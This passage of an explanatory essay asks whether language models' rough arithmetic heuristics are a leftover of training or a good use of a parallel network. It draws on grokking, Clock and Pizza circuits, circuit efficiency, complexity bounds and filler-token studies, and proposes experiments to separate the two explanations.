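In the third test, Nikankin and colleagues looked for a separate method. At each checkpoint, they took 50 solved problems per operator and switched off 5, 10 or 25 neurons per layer whose heuristics fit the problem. Switching off 25 per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced it much less. If the model had also had a separate method at step 23,000, it should have kept solving some of these problems, but the researchers found no sign of one.

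The main weakness of the experiment is that Pythia is bad at arithmetic. Even the final model solves only 30% of additions, 27% of multiplications and 4% of subtractions in the range tested. The experiment therefore shows how a model that is bad at arithmetic develops, but not whether a good one, such as Llama 3 8B, starts with similar rules and later replaces them.

It also leaves out the first 16% of training. The model could have started by memorising common sums and moved on to rules before step 23,000. The third test would not detect a method that used the same neurons, as a carry procedure might.

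Nikankin and colleagues leave open whether regularisation would keep a model from overfitting to its early strategies. Regularisation is any pressure during training towards simpler solutions, usually a penalty on large weights. Such a penalty can cause very small networks to replace a crude method with a clean one.

### A network that replaces its first method

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, which means that sums wrap round after 112, so 100 + 50 is 37. The network trained repeatedly on 30% of the 12,769 possible problems.

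The model soon solved all the problems in its training set but failed on problems outside it. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those other problems rose to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

The finished network uses the Clock method, which Kantamneni and Tegmark later proposed for GPT-J. It gives each candidate answer c a score of roughly

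s(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

If all five circles had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the two adjacent numbers would each score about −2. The periods are unrelated to base 10. For k = 14, the period is 113/14, or about 8.07, and the network never receives any digits.

The evidence for this method is much stronger in this network than in GPT-J. Nanda and colleagues found that the network's neurons contain both products from the identity for cos(a + b), with almost equal strength. The network's loss (its prediction error) fell by 70% when they removed everything except the five frequencies from the logits, and rose significantly when they removed any one of the five.

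Knowing the final method, they could look for it at earlier points in training. They measured the loss with only the five frequencies left in, which shows how well the Clock method works by itself. They also measured the loss on the training problems with the five frequencies taken out, which shows how much the network still relies on memorised answers. These measures divide training into three phases:

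| Phase | Passes through the data | New problems | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Fails | Stores the training answers and doesn't use the five frequencies |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Still fails | Gradually builds the Clock method and relies on it more |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Suddenly succeeds | Sheds the memorised answers |

The network gradually builds a general method over about 8,000 training passes before it suddenly succeeds on new problems. Its accuracy on those problems hardly changes during that time, presumably because the memorised part still interferes with the answers.

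The change depends on weight decay, a form of regularisation that pushes all weights towards zero throughout training. In these networks, weaker weight decay delayed the change considerably, and without weight decay or some other regularisation it never happened. The amount of data also matters. With enough training problems, the network learned to solve new problems at the same time as the ones it was trained on.

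### Why the clean method wins

Once a network solves every training problem, it might seem to have no reason to change. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why it does. Training minimises

prediction error + α × ½ × (sum of squared weights),

where α sets the strength of the weight decay. The network can still reduce the first part by making its correct answers more confident, which takes larger logits. Larger logits normally need larger weights, and these increase the second part. Training therefore favours whichever method produces large logits from small weights. Varma and colleagues call such a method efficient.

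Which method is more efficient depends on the amount of training data. Suppose, for illustration, that storing one answer takes 1 unit of weight and the Clock method takes 1,000 units however many problems there are. The two methods then use the same amount of weight at 1,000 training problems, which is the critical size in this example. Memorising is more efficient below that size, and the Clock method is more efficient above it.

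For generalisation to be delayed, the general method has to be more efficient than memorising but slower to learn, so that the network memorises first. In a simple simulation with two competing methods, Varma and colleagues saw the delay only when both conditions held. The general method never took over when it was less efficient, and the network generalised from the start when the two methods were equally fast to learn.

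Their account also predicted effects that nobody had reported. If a network with the general method continues training on a set well below the critical size, memorising becomes more efficient than the general method again, and the network should lose the ability to solve new problems. Accuracy on new problems did fall, from 100% to nearly zero, and the training-set size at which this happened did not depend on the strength of the weight decay. Varma and colleagues call this "ungrokking".

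Near the critical size, the two methods should be about equally strong, and a network might end up with a mixture. The researchers trained 200 networks on sets of 1,500 to 2,050 problems, and at least six clearly ended up solving only some new problems, including one that solved 83%. Many others stayed at a middling level for millions of passes before they generalised fully, so some of the six might also have done so with more training.

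Varma and colleagues acknowledge that the account is incomplete, because other researchers have seen delayed generalisation without weight decay. They suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar bias. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still presents the competition between the two methods as an explanation of grokking. It adds that researchers can produce or eliminate the effect by changing the size of the network's starting weights.

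This explanation is harder to apply to a language model's heuristics. Varma and colleagues point out that it requires two groups of methods, one quick to learn but inefficient and the other slow to learn but efficient, with nothing in between. They expect realistic models to contain many circuits with a wide range of learning speeds and efficiencies.

Heuristics seem to lie between memorised answers and a general method. A rule for results from 150 to 180 uses one neuron and helps with thousands of subtractions, including many that never appeared in the training data. Weight decay could therefore favour heuristics over memorised answers without pushing the model towards a single general method. If so, regularisation may not do what Nikankin and colleagues hope, or it may need a different kind of penalty. Varma and colleagues also warn that efficiency is not well defined for circuits that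 don't fit their training data perfectly, and Pythia gets most sums wrong.

### The Pizza method and other solutions

Even in modular addition, training doesn't always lead to the Clock method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many small networks to add modulo 59 and found another method, which they named Pizza.

A Pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a twelve-hour clock face, for example, 8 + 5 and 10 + 3 both equal 1. The midpoint between 8 and 5 lies in the direction of 6:30 from the centre, and the midpoint between 10 and 3 lies in the opposite direction, towards 12:30, so both midpoints are on the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to determine which line is closest to the midpoint. The area around each line looks like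 two opposite slices of a pizza.

In general, if the two numbers have angles A and B, the midpoint is

cos((A − B)/2) × [cos((A + B)/2), sin((A + B)/2)].

The part in brackets gives half the angle of the sum. The factor in front can be negative, which is why the midpoint sometimes lands on the opposite side. The factor is zero when the two numbers are directly opposite each other, and a single circle isn't enough to distinguish such sums. On a clock, for example, the midpoint of 10 and 4 and the midpoint of 11 and 5 are both at the centre, although the answers are 2 and 4.

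The network avoids this problem by using several circles, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left one network with a single circle, it solved 32.8% of problems, compared with 91.4% with three circles. Several imperfect copies of one method thus correct each other's errors, much as the heuristics in a bag are supposed to.

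Which method a network learns depends partly on what its components can do easily. The Clock method requires multiplying values, which attention can do in these networks. The Pizza method mainly needs absolute values, which simple neurons can compute. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention from none to normal. Networks with strong attention mostly learned Clock, and those with weak attention mostly learned Pizza. Wider networks, which have more capable neurons, needed stronger attention to favor Clock.

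Some networks may use both methods, Clock on some circles and Pizza on others. Many networks that solved every test problem used neither method in a recognisable form. Only 34% of those with one layer, and 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers, passed the researchers' strict test for numbers arranged in circles. In some of the others, the numbers lay along a line or on a more complicated curve.

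*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* finds a common structure in Clock and Pizza networks. According to the paper, each neuron responds to a set of numbers that lie close together on one circle, and the answer is the number that belongs to all the active sets. In both kinds of network, the number of different frequencies grows roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. Solutions with a single frequency exist, but they separate right from wrong answers poorly, and training rarely produces them.

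On this description, even the tiny networks look a little like a bag of heuristics. Each neuron narrows down the answer, as the rules "between 150 and 180" and "ends in 8" do when the answer is 158. In the tiny networks, though, a few frequencies determine all the sets, so the rules fit together and cover every case.

### Why different models learn the same periods

Large language models vary far more than these small networks in size, design and training data, yet they represent numbers in very similar ways. Fu and colleagues found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in transformers such as GPT-2, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, in models with quite different designs, such as Mamba and Kimi Linear, and in older word embeddings such as GloVe. The researchers call this convergent evolution, after the way unrelated animals independently evolved eyes.

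A wave can be present without the last digit being easy to read, so Fu and colleagues looked for the causes of each separately. They trained a transformer with about 300 million parameters on web text, varying the text or how much of it the model could use at once, and measured how well a linear probe could read the last digit from the embeddings. On their scale, 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Change | Score for the last digit |
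|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers can interact | 77.2 |
| Text cut into pieces of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| No two numbers can interact | 45.0 |
| Text cut into pieces of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers replaced by a sequence of numbers from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced by a random one, with overall frequencies unchanged | About 0 |

The waves were almost identical in every row. They need only how often each number appears, which varies with a period of ten, probably because people write round numbers more often. For the last digit to be readable, the model also has to learn which words each number appears with and which other numbers appear near it.

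This difference seems to matter for arithmetic. Fu and colleagues further trained the models from the first and last rows on addition with six- and nine-digit numbers. The model that had learned from the original text improved much faster, although both had started with similar waves.

The network's design also matters. Adding residual connections, which let each layer add to its input as a transformer's layers do, raised the LSTM's score from chance to 39. The choice of optimizer had a smaller effect, as the transformer scored 85.4 with one and 72.1 with another.

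Models are most alike in the periods tied to base 10. A probe could read remainders after division by 7 and 9 fairly well from the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, but not from GPT-2 or Llama 3 8B. Some larger or newer models therefore learn more about numbers than what the models all share.

Both the waves and the probe's accuracy grew smoothly during training on text, without the sudden jump seen in modular addition. Fu and colleagues argue that this is because a language model is continually trained on new text, so it doesn't start by memorising a fixed set of examples. Their networks trained on nine-digit addition also improved smoothly. A delay appeared only with three-digit sums, where the network was trained on the same 500,000 or so problems about a thousand times. In one run, it solved all its training problems long before it could solve new ones.

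If pretraining does little to encourage memorisation first, we shouldn't expect a dramatic shift from one method to another. The lack of such a shift in the Pythia experiment is then only weak evidence that the model is stuck.

### Accident or shared pressure?

Training is path-dependent if its result depends on the stages the model passes through as well as on the data and the training objective. The bag of heuristics could be path-dependent if the first useful rules shape everything the model learns afterwards.

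Some results show that a network's starting point and training method affect what it learns. The three-digit networks formed different representations depending on the random seed and the optimizer. GPT-2 XL learned features with short periods when it started from pretrained weights, but not when it learned addition from scratch. The multiplication networks failed or succeeded depending on how the researchers trained them.

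Ungrokking, by contrast, suggests that a network's final method depends on its current training data rather than on what it learned first. Networks that had already learned the general method switched to memorising when a smaller training set made memorising more efficient. But these were tiny networks trained for a very long time on a single task, so a language model might not change as easily.

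Pythia's heuristics grew gradually, as we would expect if training adds one small improvement after another and never reorganises the whole. However, the Clock method, which is a clean algorithm, also grew gradually, over thousands of passes, so gradual growth does not establish that training works this way. Neither does the survival of early heuristics, because a model would also keep its early rules if they were good ones.

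Convergence between models is better evidence that the way they represent numbers is not accidental. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would be unlikely to arrive at the same periods if chance events in training determined their representations. But almost all these models learn by small steps, and a bias in that kind of search could also lead them to the same periods.

Fu and colleagues tested PPMI, an older method that builds word embeddings by counting how often words occur together and involves no training by small steps. It still scored 27.1 for the last digit, so at least some of the structure must come from the text itself. The transformer's much higher score could reflect its design, its training or both.

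Even so, models that store numbers in the same way may still combine them by different rules, as the Clock and Pizza networks do.

Researchers could test directly whether the order in which heuristics form matters by training one language model several times with different random seeds and comparing the heuristics in each copy. If the same kinds of heuristics appeared in a different order but ended up with similar importance, the order would matter little. Researchers could also change the training data and see which heuristics form earlier or later. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) takes this approach to a task in which models compare entities, examining when each heuristic emerges during pretraining and which properties of the data drive it.

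## Good use of a parallel machine or leftover of training: testing both explanations

Even if a model's heuristics form in an accidental order, the finished collection could be the best arithmetic program the network can run, or it could fall well short of that. To tell which, we need a standard that accounts for the network's limits.

### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed such a standard for AI systems in general. They separate a machine M from the set of programs it can run, L(M). The bounded-optimal program is

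l* = argmax Σ p(E) × V(l, M, E), over all programs l in L(M).

Here E is an environment the program might run in, p(E) is the probability of E, and V(l, M, E) is the value of the outcome when machine M runs program l in E. "Argmax" picks the program with the highest total. For Llama 3 8B, the machine is the network's design, and a program is one setting of its eight billion weights.

Russell and Subramanian give the example of a chess computer with 8 megabytes of memory. No program can make it play perfectly under tournament rules, but only a finite number of programs fit in its memory, so at least one of them has the best expected results. The definition depends only on results, and they agree with the philosopher Daniel Dennett that the best procedure may be "neither elegant nor illuminating", so the untidiness of a bag of heuristics doesn't count against it.

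They also show that the best program for a simple machine with a fixed deadline is the decision procedure with the best results among those that finish in time. A single pass through Llama 3 8B has a similar deadline, because the model has to answer after 32 layers. Finishing early has no value under such a deadline, so a method that needs two layers is no better than an equally accurate one that needs 16.

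To apply the definition to Llama, one has to fix four things:

- the machine, including its layers, width, tokens and numerical precision, and whether it can write out steps or use a calculator
- the distribution of sums, from 2 + 2 to long numbers with many carries
- the value of near misses, such as 157 when the answer is 158
- the cost of capacity, meaning how much worse the model gets at other text if arithmetic takes up more of its weights

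Training rewards a rule that narrows down the answer to a sum, even if the model still can't give the exact answer. The model's loss on a sum is −ln P, where P is the probability it gives the correct answer. A model that considers 1,000 answers equally likely has a loss of 6.9. If a rule narrows these to the 31 numbers from 150 to 180, the loss falls to 3.4, and if another rule adds that the answer ends in 8, it falls to 1.1. Narrowing 31 candidates to three would make little difference to someone who needs the exact answer.

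This calculation fits both explanations. Partial rules are useful, and they are easy to find in small steps because each one helps on its own.

### Arguments for good use

Adding hundred-digit numbers column by column takes a hundred steps, and Llama 3 8B has only 32 layers. Partial rules, however, can all run at the same time.

Overlapping rules also tolerate noise. In the earlier example, small boosts from twenty neurons made 158 about 55 times as likely as 168. If two of them fail to fire, 158 is still about 37 times as likely. A procedure with a single neuron for the carry would fail whenever that neuron did. But a network could also keep several copies of an exact carry step, so noise tolerance is an argument for redundancy more than for rough rules.

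Goodfire comes closest to arguing directly for the good-use explanation. A network has a finite number of parameters, so training encourages it to use the same ones for related tasks. Goodfire calls Llama's use of one adder for both months and plain sums "efficient and elegant". Naganna and colleagues found the same neurons at work in symbols, code and word problems, which is another example of reuse. However, an exact adder could serve just as many tasks, and the 28 neurons Goodfire describes look more like a clean method than most of the bag does.

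A better argument may be that people write short numbers far more often than long ones, so a program can do well on average while failing at long sums. Suppose one program solves 99% of short sums and 10% of long ones, while another solves 97% of both. The first is better on average if fewer than about 2% of sums are long. This explains why a model might fail at long carries, but not why it would make mistakes on short sums.

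### What a fixed number of layers can do

The argument from depth assumes that exact addition has to go column by column. Complexity theory shows that it doesn't.

Theorists study parallel computation with circuits, which are networks of simple gates arranged in layers. Addition belongs to the class AC0, which contains the problems that AND, OR and NOT gates can solve in a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. Each gate can have any number of inputs, and the number of gates can grow no faster than a polynomial in the input length n, such as n².

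To see why, recall that each column makes a carry, passes one on or stops it. Column k receives a carry if some column j to its right makes one and every column in between passes it on:

carry into k = OR over all j to the right of k of (j makes a carry AND every column between j and k passes it on).

The hundreds column receives a carry if the tens column produces one or passes on a carry from the units. A circuit can check all such conditions for every column at once, so it needs no more layers for a hundred columns than for three. The number of conditions does grow. It is n(n + 1)/2 for n columns, which is 6 for three columns and 5,050 for a hundred. Charles Babbage designed mechanisms to anticipate carries in the nineteenth century, and electronic adders use the same idea.

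Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, proved similar results for transformers. They fixed the number of layers and asked how wide the network must be for numbers with n digits:

| Task | Standard precision | Low precision |
|---|---|---|
| Add two numbers | Same width for any length | Width of order n² is enough |
| Add many numbers | Same width for any length | Wider than any polynomial |
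| Multiply two numbers | Width of order n² is enough | Wider than any polynomial |

Low precision gives each value inside the network a small, fixed number of bits, such as 4 or 8. Standard precision lets the number of bits grow slowly with the length of the input, and Feng and colleagues treat ordinary 32-bit numbers as an example. Low precision makes it difficult to add many numbers or to multiply because single neurons can't store the intermediate totals. In their experiments, which included Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, low-precision models were adequate at adding two numbers but did much worse on these harder tasks.

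In these proofs, the network writes its answer one token at a time, using a separate pass for each. The first token can depend on every digit in the problem, so the network can't simply spread the carries over several passes.

A single pass is also limited in what it can compute. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that circuits with a fixed number of layers can simulate any transformer whose numerical precision grows logarithmically with input length. These circuits use threshold gates, which check whether at least a certain number of their inputs are on. The problems they can solve with a polynomial number of gates form the class TC0. Most theorists believe that TC0 is smaller than the class of all problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. If they are right, there are problems that no such transformer can solve exactly at every size, such as solving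 systems of linear equations.

The TC0 limit doesn't rule out exact arithmetic, because addition and multiplication are both in TC0. It applies only to inputs that can grow without bound, so it has little bearing on a problem as short as 226 − 68. It also no longer holds once a model can read its own earlier output.

Fixed depth therefore doesn't force a model to use heuristics. However, the proofs show only that suitable weights exist for a network devoted to arithmetic, not that training can find those weights or that they would fit into a network that also has to write poems and code.

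The theory also does not count against an ensemble of rules. A threshold gate in effect counts votes, much as a model adds up the support for 158, and enough precise votes can give an exact answer. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that the limits of parallel machines could be an advantage if they steer learning in a useful direction, though they say they have no evidence for this.

### What the heuristics cost

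An addition table with one neuron for every pair of numbers from 0 to 300 would need 301 × 301 = 90,601 neurons. Nikankin and colleagues needed to keep only 3,200 neurons in the later layers, about one for every 28 pairs.

Each neuron in Llama 3 8B has two keys and one value vector, each with 4,096 weights. The cost is therefore

3,200 × 3 × 4,096 ≈ 39 million weights,

or about 0.5% of the model. The table would take 1.1 billion weights, about 14%. All four operators together would need at most 2% of the model with heuristics, and less in practice because their neurons overlap.

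Even 0.5% overstates how much of the model is devoted to arithmetic if the same neurons do other work. Earlier research found features used for both sums and citations, and neurons that respond to sums as well as to years or presidents. But Naganna and colleagues report that switching off arithmetic neurons severely damages arithmetic while leaving many other abilities largely intact, so many of these neurons may be fairly specialised. The count also leaves out attention and the early layers, and the cut-off of 200 neurons per layer is somewhat arbitrary.

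The heuristics need far fewer weights than a table, but a clean method might need even fewer. The 28 neurons that add on circles in Llama 3.1 8B have only about 344,000 weights. Once the sum's position on each circle is available, the model could in principle score every candidate without more neurons, because the cosine score from the 15 + 93 example is a sum of products, which is what the final conversion into logits computes.

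In the real network, the circles are noisy and share space with other information, so later neurons may be needed to sharpen the result. Nobody has shown how many neurons this takes. If a few hundred would do, most of the 3,200 would use capacity for little benefit.

### Arguments for a leftover

Better algorithms clearly exist for some similar networks. Small networks trained only to add learn to carry exactly, and the University of Chicago's *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication?* describes an efficient multiplication structure that the ordinarily trained network never develops.

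A public challenge clearly shows the gap between what a network can do and what training finds. Dimitris Papailiopoulos invited people to build the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. The coding agents that began the contest trained networks with 6,080 and 1,644 parameters. By 2026, other entrants had trained a network with 62 parameters, while the smallest network with weights set by hand had 10. Both solved every test problem. According to the challenge, hand-made solutions can be smaller because gradient descent doesn't have to discover them.

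These networks generate one digit per pass and take their earlier digits as input, so they don't show how small a single-pass adder could be. Using fewer parameters makes a better program only if the network can use the spare ones for something else, and a network that only adds has nothing else to use them for.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general argument by comparing networks trained by gradient descent to draw a single image with networks found by an open-ended evolutionary search. Both kinds drew the same image, but the trained networks were disorganised inside, while the evolved ones came close to having a separate part for each aspect of the image. The search method can therefore affect a network's internals even when the output is identical.

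By Russell and Subramanian's definition, however, two networks that produce the same output in every environment have the same value. The disorder matters only if it makes a network worse at something, such as generalising or learning new tasks, as Kumar and colleagues suspect it does. Likewise, we could call disorderly heuristics in Llama suboptimal only if they made it less accurate somewhere.

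Llama's mistakes on short sums suggest that its heuristics may be a leftover of training. It gets 3% of additions of numbers up to 300 wrong, although exact addition of three-digit numbers needs only six carry conditions. The heuristics also seem wasteful, since the problems Llama fails have more matching neurons than those it solves, and some of Pythia's heuristics fade during training.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training and architecture, rather than adjustments to a finished model's activations. That advice is sound under either explanation. Better training should help if the heuristics are a leftover of training. If they are the best program for the model's parallel architecture, only a different architecture or different data can help.

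### Positions that wait

In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3 8B can do calculations such as 42 + 20 − 15 without much of its capacity for combining numbers. The model could work out 42 + 20 at the position of the 20 and subtract 15 later. To test whether it needs to, they blocked most of the exchange of information between positions.

For the first layers, they replaced the representation at each position with an average:

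new representation of token t = average over all prompts of the same form that have the same token at that position.

For the 20, this is an average over prompts such as 7 + 20 − 3 and 88 + 20 − 51. It preserves the model's information about the number 20 in a calculation of this form, but removes everything about the 42 and the 15. The model still did well with the averages in place for 15 layers, but failed when they covered 16.

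The researchers then let only the last position read the others, and only for the next two layers. In all later layers, it had to continue with what it had collected. (They always left access to a marker at the start of the text, because models fail without it.) The table shows the share of problems solved by the full model that this reduced version also solved:

| Calculation | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
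|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| A + B − C | 94.4% | 97.4% |
| A − B − C | 99.5% | 98.3% |
| A − B + C | 31.2% | 96.7% |
| A + B | 85.4% | 77.1% |
| A − B | 98.7% | 88.9% |
| A × B | 71.0% | 50.3% |
| A ÷ B | 88.7% | 77.9% |

Sums of three numbers therefore need only the numbers themselves from the earlier positions, and the last position does the whole calculation in the second half of the network. Llama 3 8B's low score on A − B + C is weaker evidence than the other scores, since the full model solves only 29.6% of those problems. The drop for multiplication is more informative, because the reduced version of Llama 3.1 8B fails half of the products the full model solves. Some of the work of multiplication must depend on exchanges that the reduced version lacks. Naganna and colleagues also point out that the reduced version fails on word problems and code.

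The early layers identify each number and the kind of calculation in the prompt, and Mamidanna and colleagues' averages preserve that work. A program that started adding at the 20 would have about twice as many layers in which to finish, but because of this early work, the late start is weaker evidence of waste, and so of a leftover, than it first seems.

Starting early also has a drawback, because when the model reads the 20, the next token could still be a minus sign, a multiplication sign or a full stop. In 42 + 20 × 3, adding first would be a mistake. Waiting 15 layers barely hurts Llama 3 8B's accuracy on three-number sums, since it solves 99.4% of A + B + C problems. The unused positions would be stronger evidence for a leftover of training if they appeared on problems that the model gets wrong.

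### Adding more room

If the last position does most of the computation, it might run out of capacity. Researchers can give the model more positions to compute in by putting filler tokens, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. The model processes the dots in parallel without writing intermediate results, so the answer still comes from a single pass. *Let’s Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better on common mathematics tests with filler than when they answered directly.

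More recent models can benefit. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two open models with 671 billion and a trillion parameters:

| Task | Model | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| A remembered fact plus a number | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| The sum of two remembered facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
| The sum of two remembered facts | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
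| A system of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| A system of equations | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |

A question about facts might ask for the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, which is 74 + 6. An equation problem might start with ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and end by asking for 3da − 79. Dots, counting and the alphabet helped about equally as filler, but scrambled sequences and very long fillers helped less. Filler before the question didn't help, presumably because the model can't work on a question it hasn't read. A third large model, Qwen 3 480B, showed no gain on addition.

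Brauer and colleagues then used the logit lens to see what the filler positions contain. When a question required adding two facts, the first number appeared early in the filler and the second later, and their sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both facts were usually still there but the sum was missing. DeepSeek V3 can almost certainly add 74 and 6 when given the numbers, but it seems to have trouble recalling and adding them in the same pass.

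To test whether the model uses these values, the researchers took pairs of equation problems with different intermediate values and copied the activity at the filler positions from the first problem into the second. The first problem's answer rose from about 236th to 15th in the model's ranking of answers to the second problem, but the model switched to that answer in only 6.4% of cases. The filler positions therefore influence the answer but don't fully determine it.

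The weights are the same with and without filler dots, so the extra accuracy must come from the extra positions the dots provide. This supports the view that the parallel machine limits what these models can do in one pass. But a better learned program might need those positions less. DeepSeek V3 could have worked out that da is 81 while reading the second equation, leaving only 3 × 81 − 79 to compute at the end. Without filler, the chain of intermediate values instead appeared at the answer position.

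Filler lets a transformer do more computation in parallel, but not more steps in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal (*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, 2025) proved that idealised transformers with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial amount of filler can solve exactly the problems in TC0. To go beyond that class, they had to let the network repeat some of its layers. Brauer and colleagues saw a similar difference in DeepSeek V3. With dots, the model spread its ordinary single-pass calculation over more positions, but with written steps it computed each value just before writing it down.

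None of Brauer and colleagues' tasks is a bare sum such as 226 − 68, so it remains open whether filler would correct Llama's mistakes. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) found that filler brought gains of up to 12.4 percentage points on multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, and smaller models tended to gain most. Brauer and colleagues tested only filler without content. Repeating the question might help more than dots, because in a second copy of 226 − 68, the position of 226 could already draw on the 68 from the first copy.

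### When the model can write or use a calculator

Written steps and calculators change the machine, and with it the value of a perfect single pass. The gain from perfecting single-pass sums is

share of sums answered in a single pass × share of those that are wrong.

If a model used heuristics for one sum in ten and got 3% of those wrong, perfect heuristics would correct only 3 sums in every 1,000. When the model uses a calculator, it mostly needs to copy the numbers and the result correctly. A designer who knew that every user had a calculator would devote few weights to mental arithmetic.

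When a model works through a sum in writing, it still does many small calculations, each in a single pass. Adding two 100-digit numbers this way means adding 100 columns. If the model gets each column right 99.9% of the time, it gets the whole sum right about 90% of the time, and at 99.99% this rises to 99%. Writing out the steps therefore makes accuracy on very simple mental sums more important and the ability to do three-digit ones less so. A column has only 200 possible cases, including the carry, so the model could memorise them all.

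But no designer sets a model's weights with its later use in mind. In pretraining, the model has to predict each token of the text in one pass, including the results of sums that somebody else worked out. If a web page contains "226 − 68 = 158", being able to subtract helps the model predict the answer, even if every later user provides a calculator. The heuristics could therefore be a good way to predict text but a poor use of weights in an assistant with tools.

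### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The easiest test would be to add dots or a second copy of the question to the short sums that Llama 3 8B gets wrong. If its accuracy rose to nearly 100%, the heuristics would be adequate and the problem would be too little computation at the last position. If nothing changed, the heuristics themselves would more likely be at fault, although a model of that size might not have learned to use the extra positions.

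Pruning could test whether redundancy is useful. Researchers could remove heuristic neurons a few at a time, briefly retrain the others, and test the network with its weights rounded to lower precision. If a network with 500 heuristic neurons lost no more accuracy from the rounding than one with all 3,200, the other 2,700 would not be needed to protect against noise.

Researchers could also train several copies of a model on text with more long carries, keeping the total number of sums the same. A network that already makes the best use of its weights can improve on long carries only by getting worse at something else. If the copies improved without getting measurably worse at anything else, a better program was probably available to the original model too.

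The most direct test would be to teach a language model a better method and see whether it lasts. Researchers could train the model to predict intermediate results, such as the carry into each column, until it adds exactly in a single pass. They would then remove this extra target, continue training on ordinary text, and compare the model with a copy that had the same amount of training on text alone. If the exact method survived and the model predicted all other text as well as the copy did, the usual heuristics would be a leftover that training had failed to replace.

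If the model drifted back to partial rules, the interpretation would depend on its loss. A drop in loss on the text as a whole would mean that the weights were more useful for other predictions, as the good-use explanation predicts. If the loss stayed the same or rose, the drift would show only that ordinary training doesn't preserve the exact method, even when the network has room for it.
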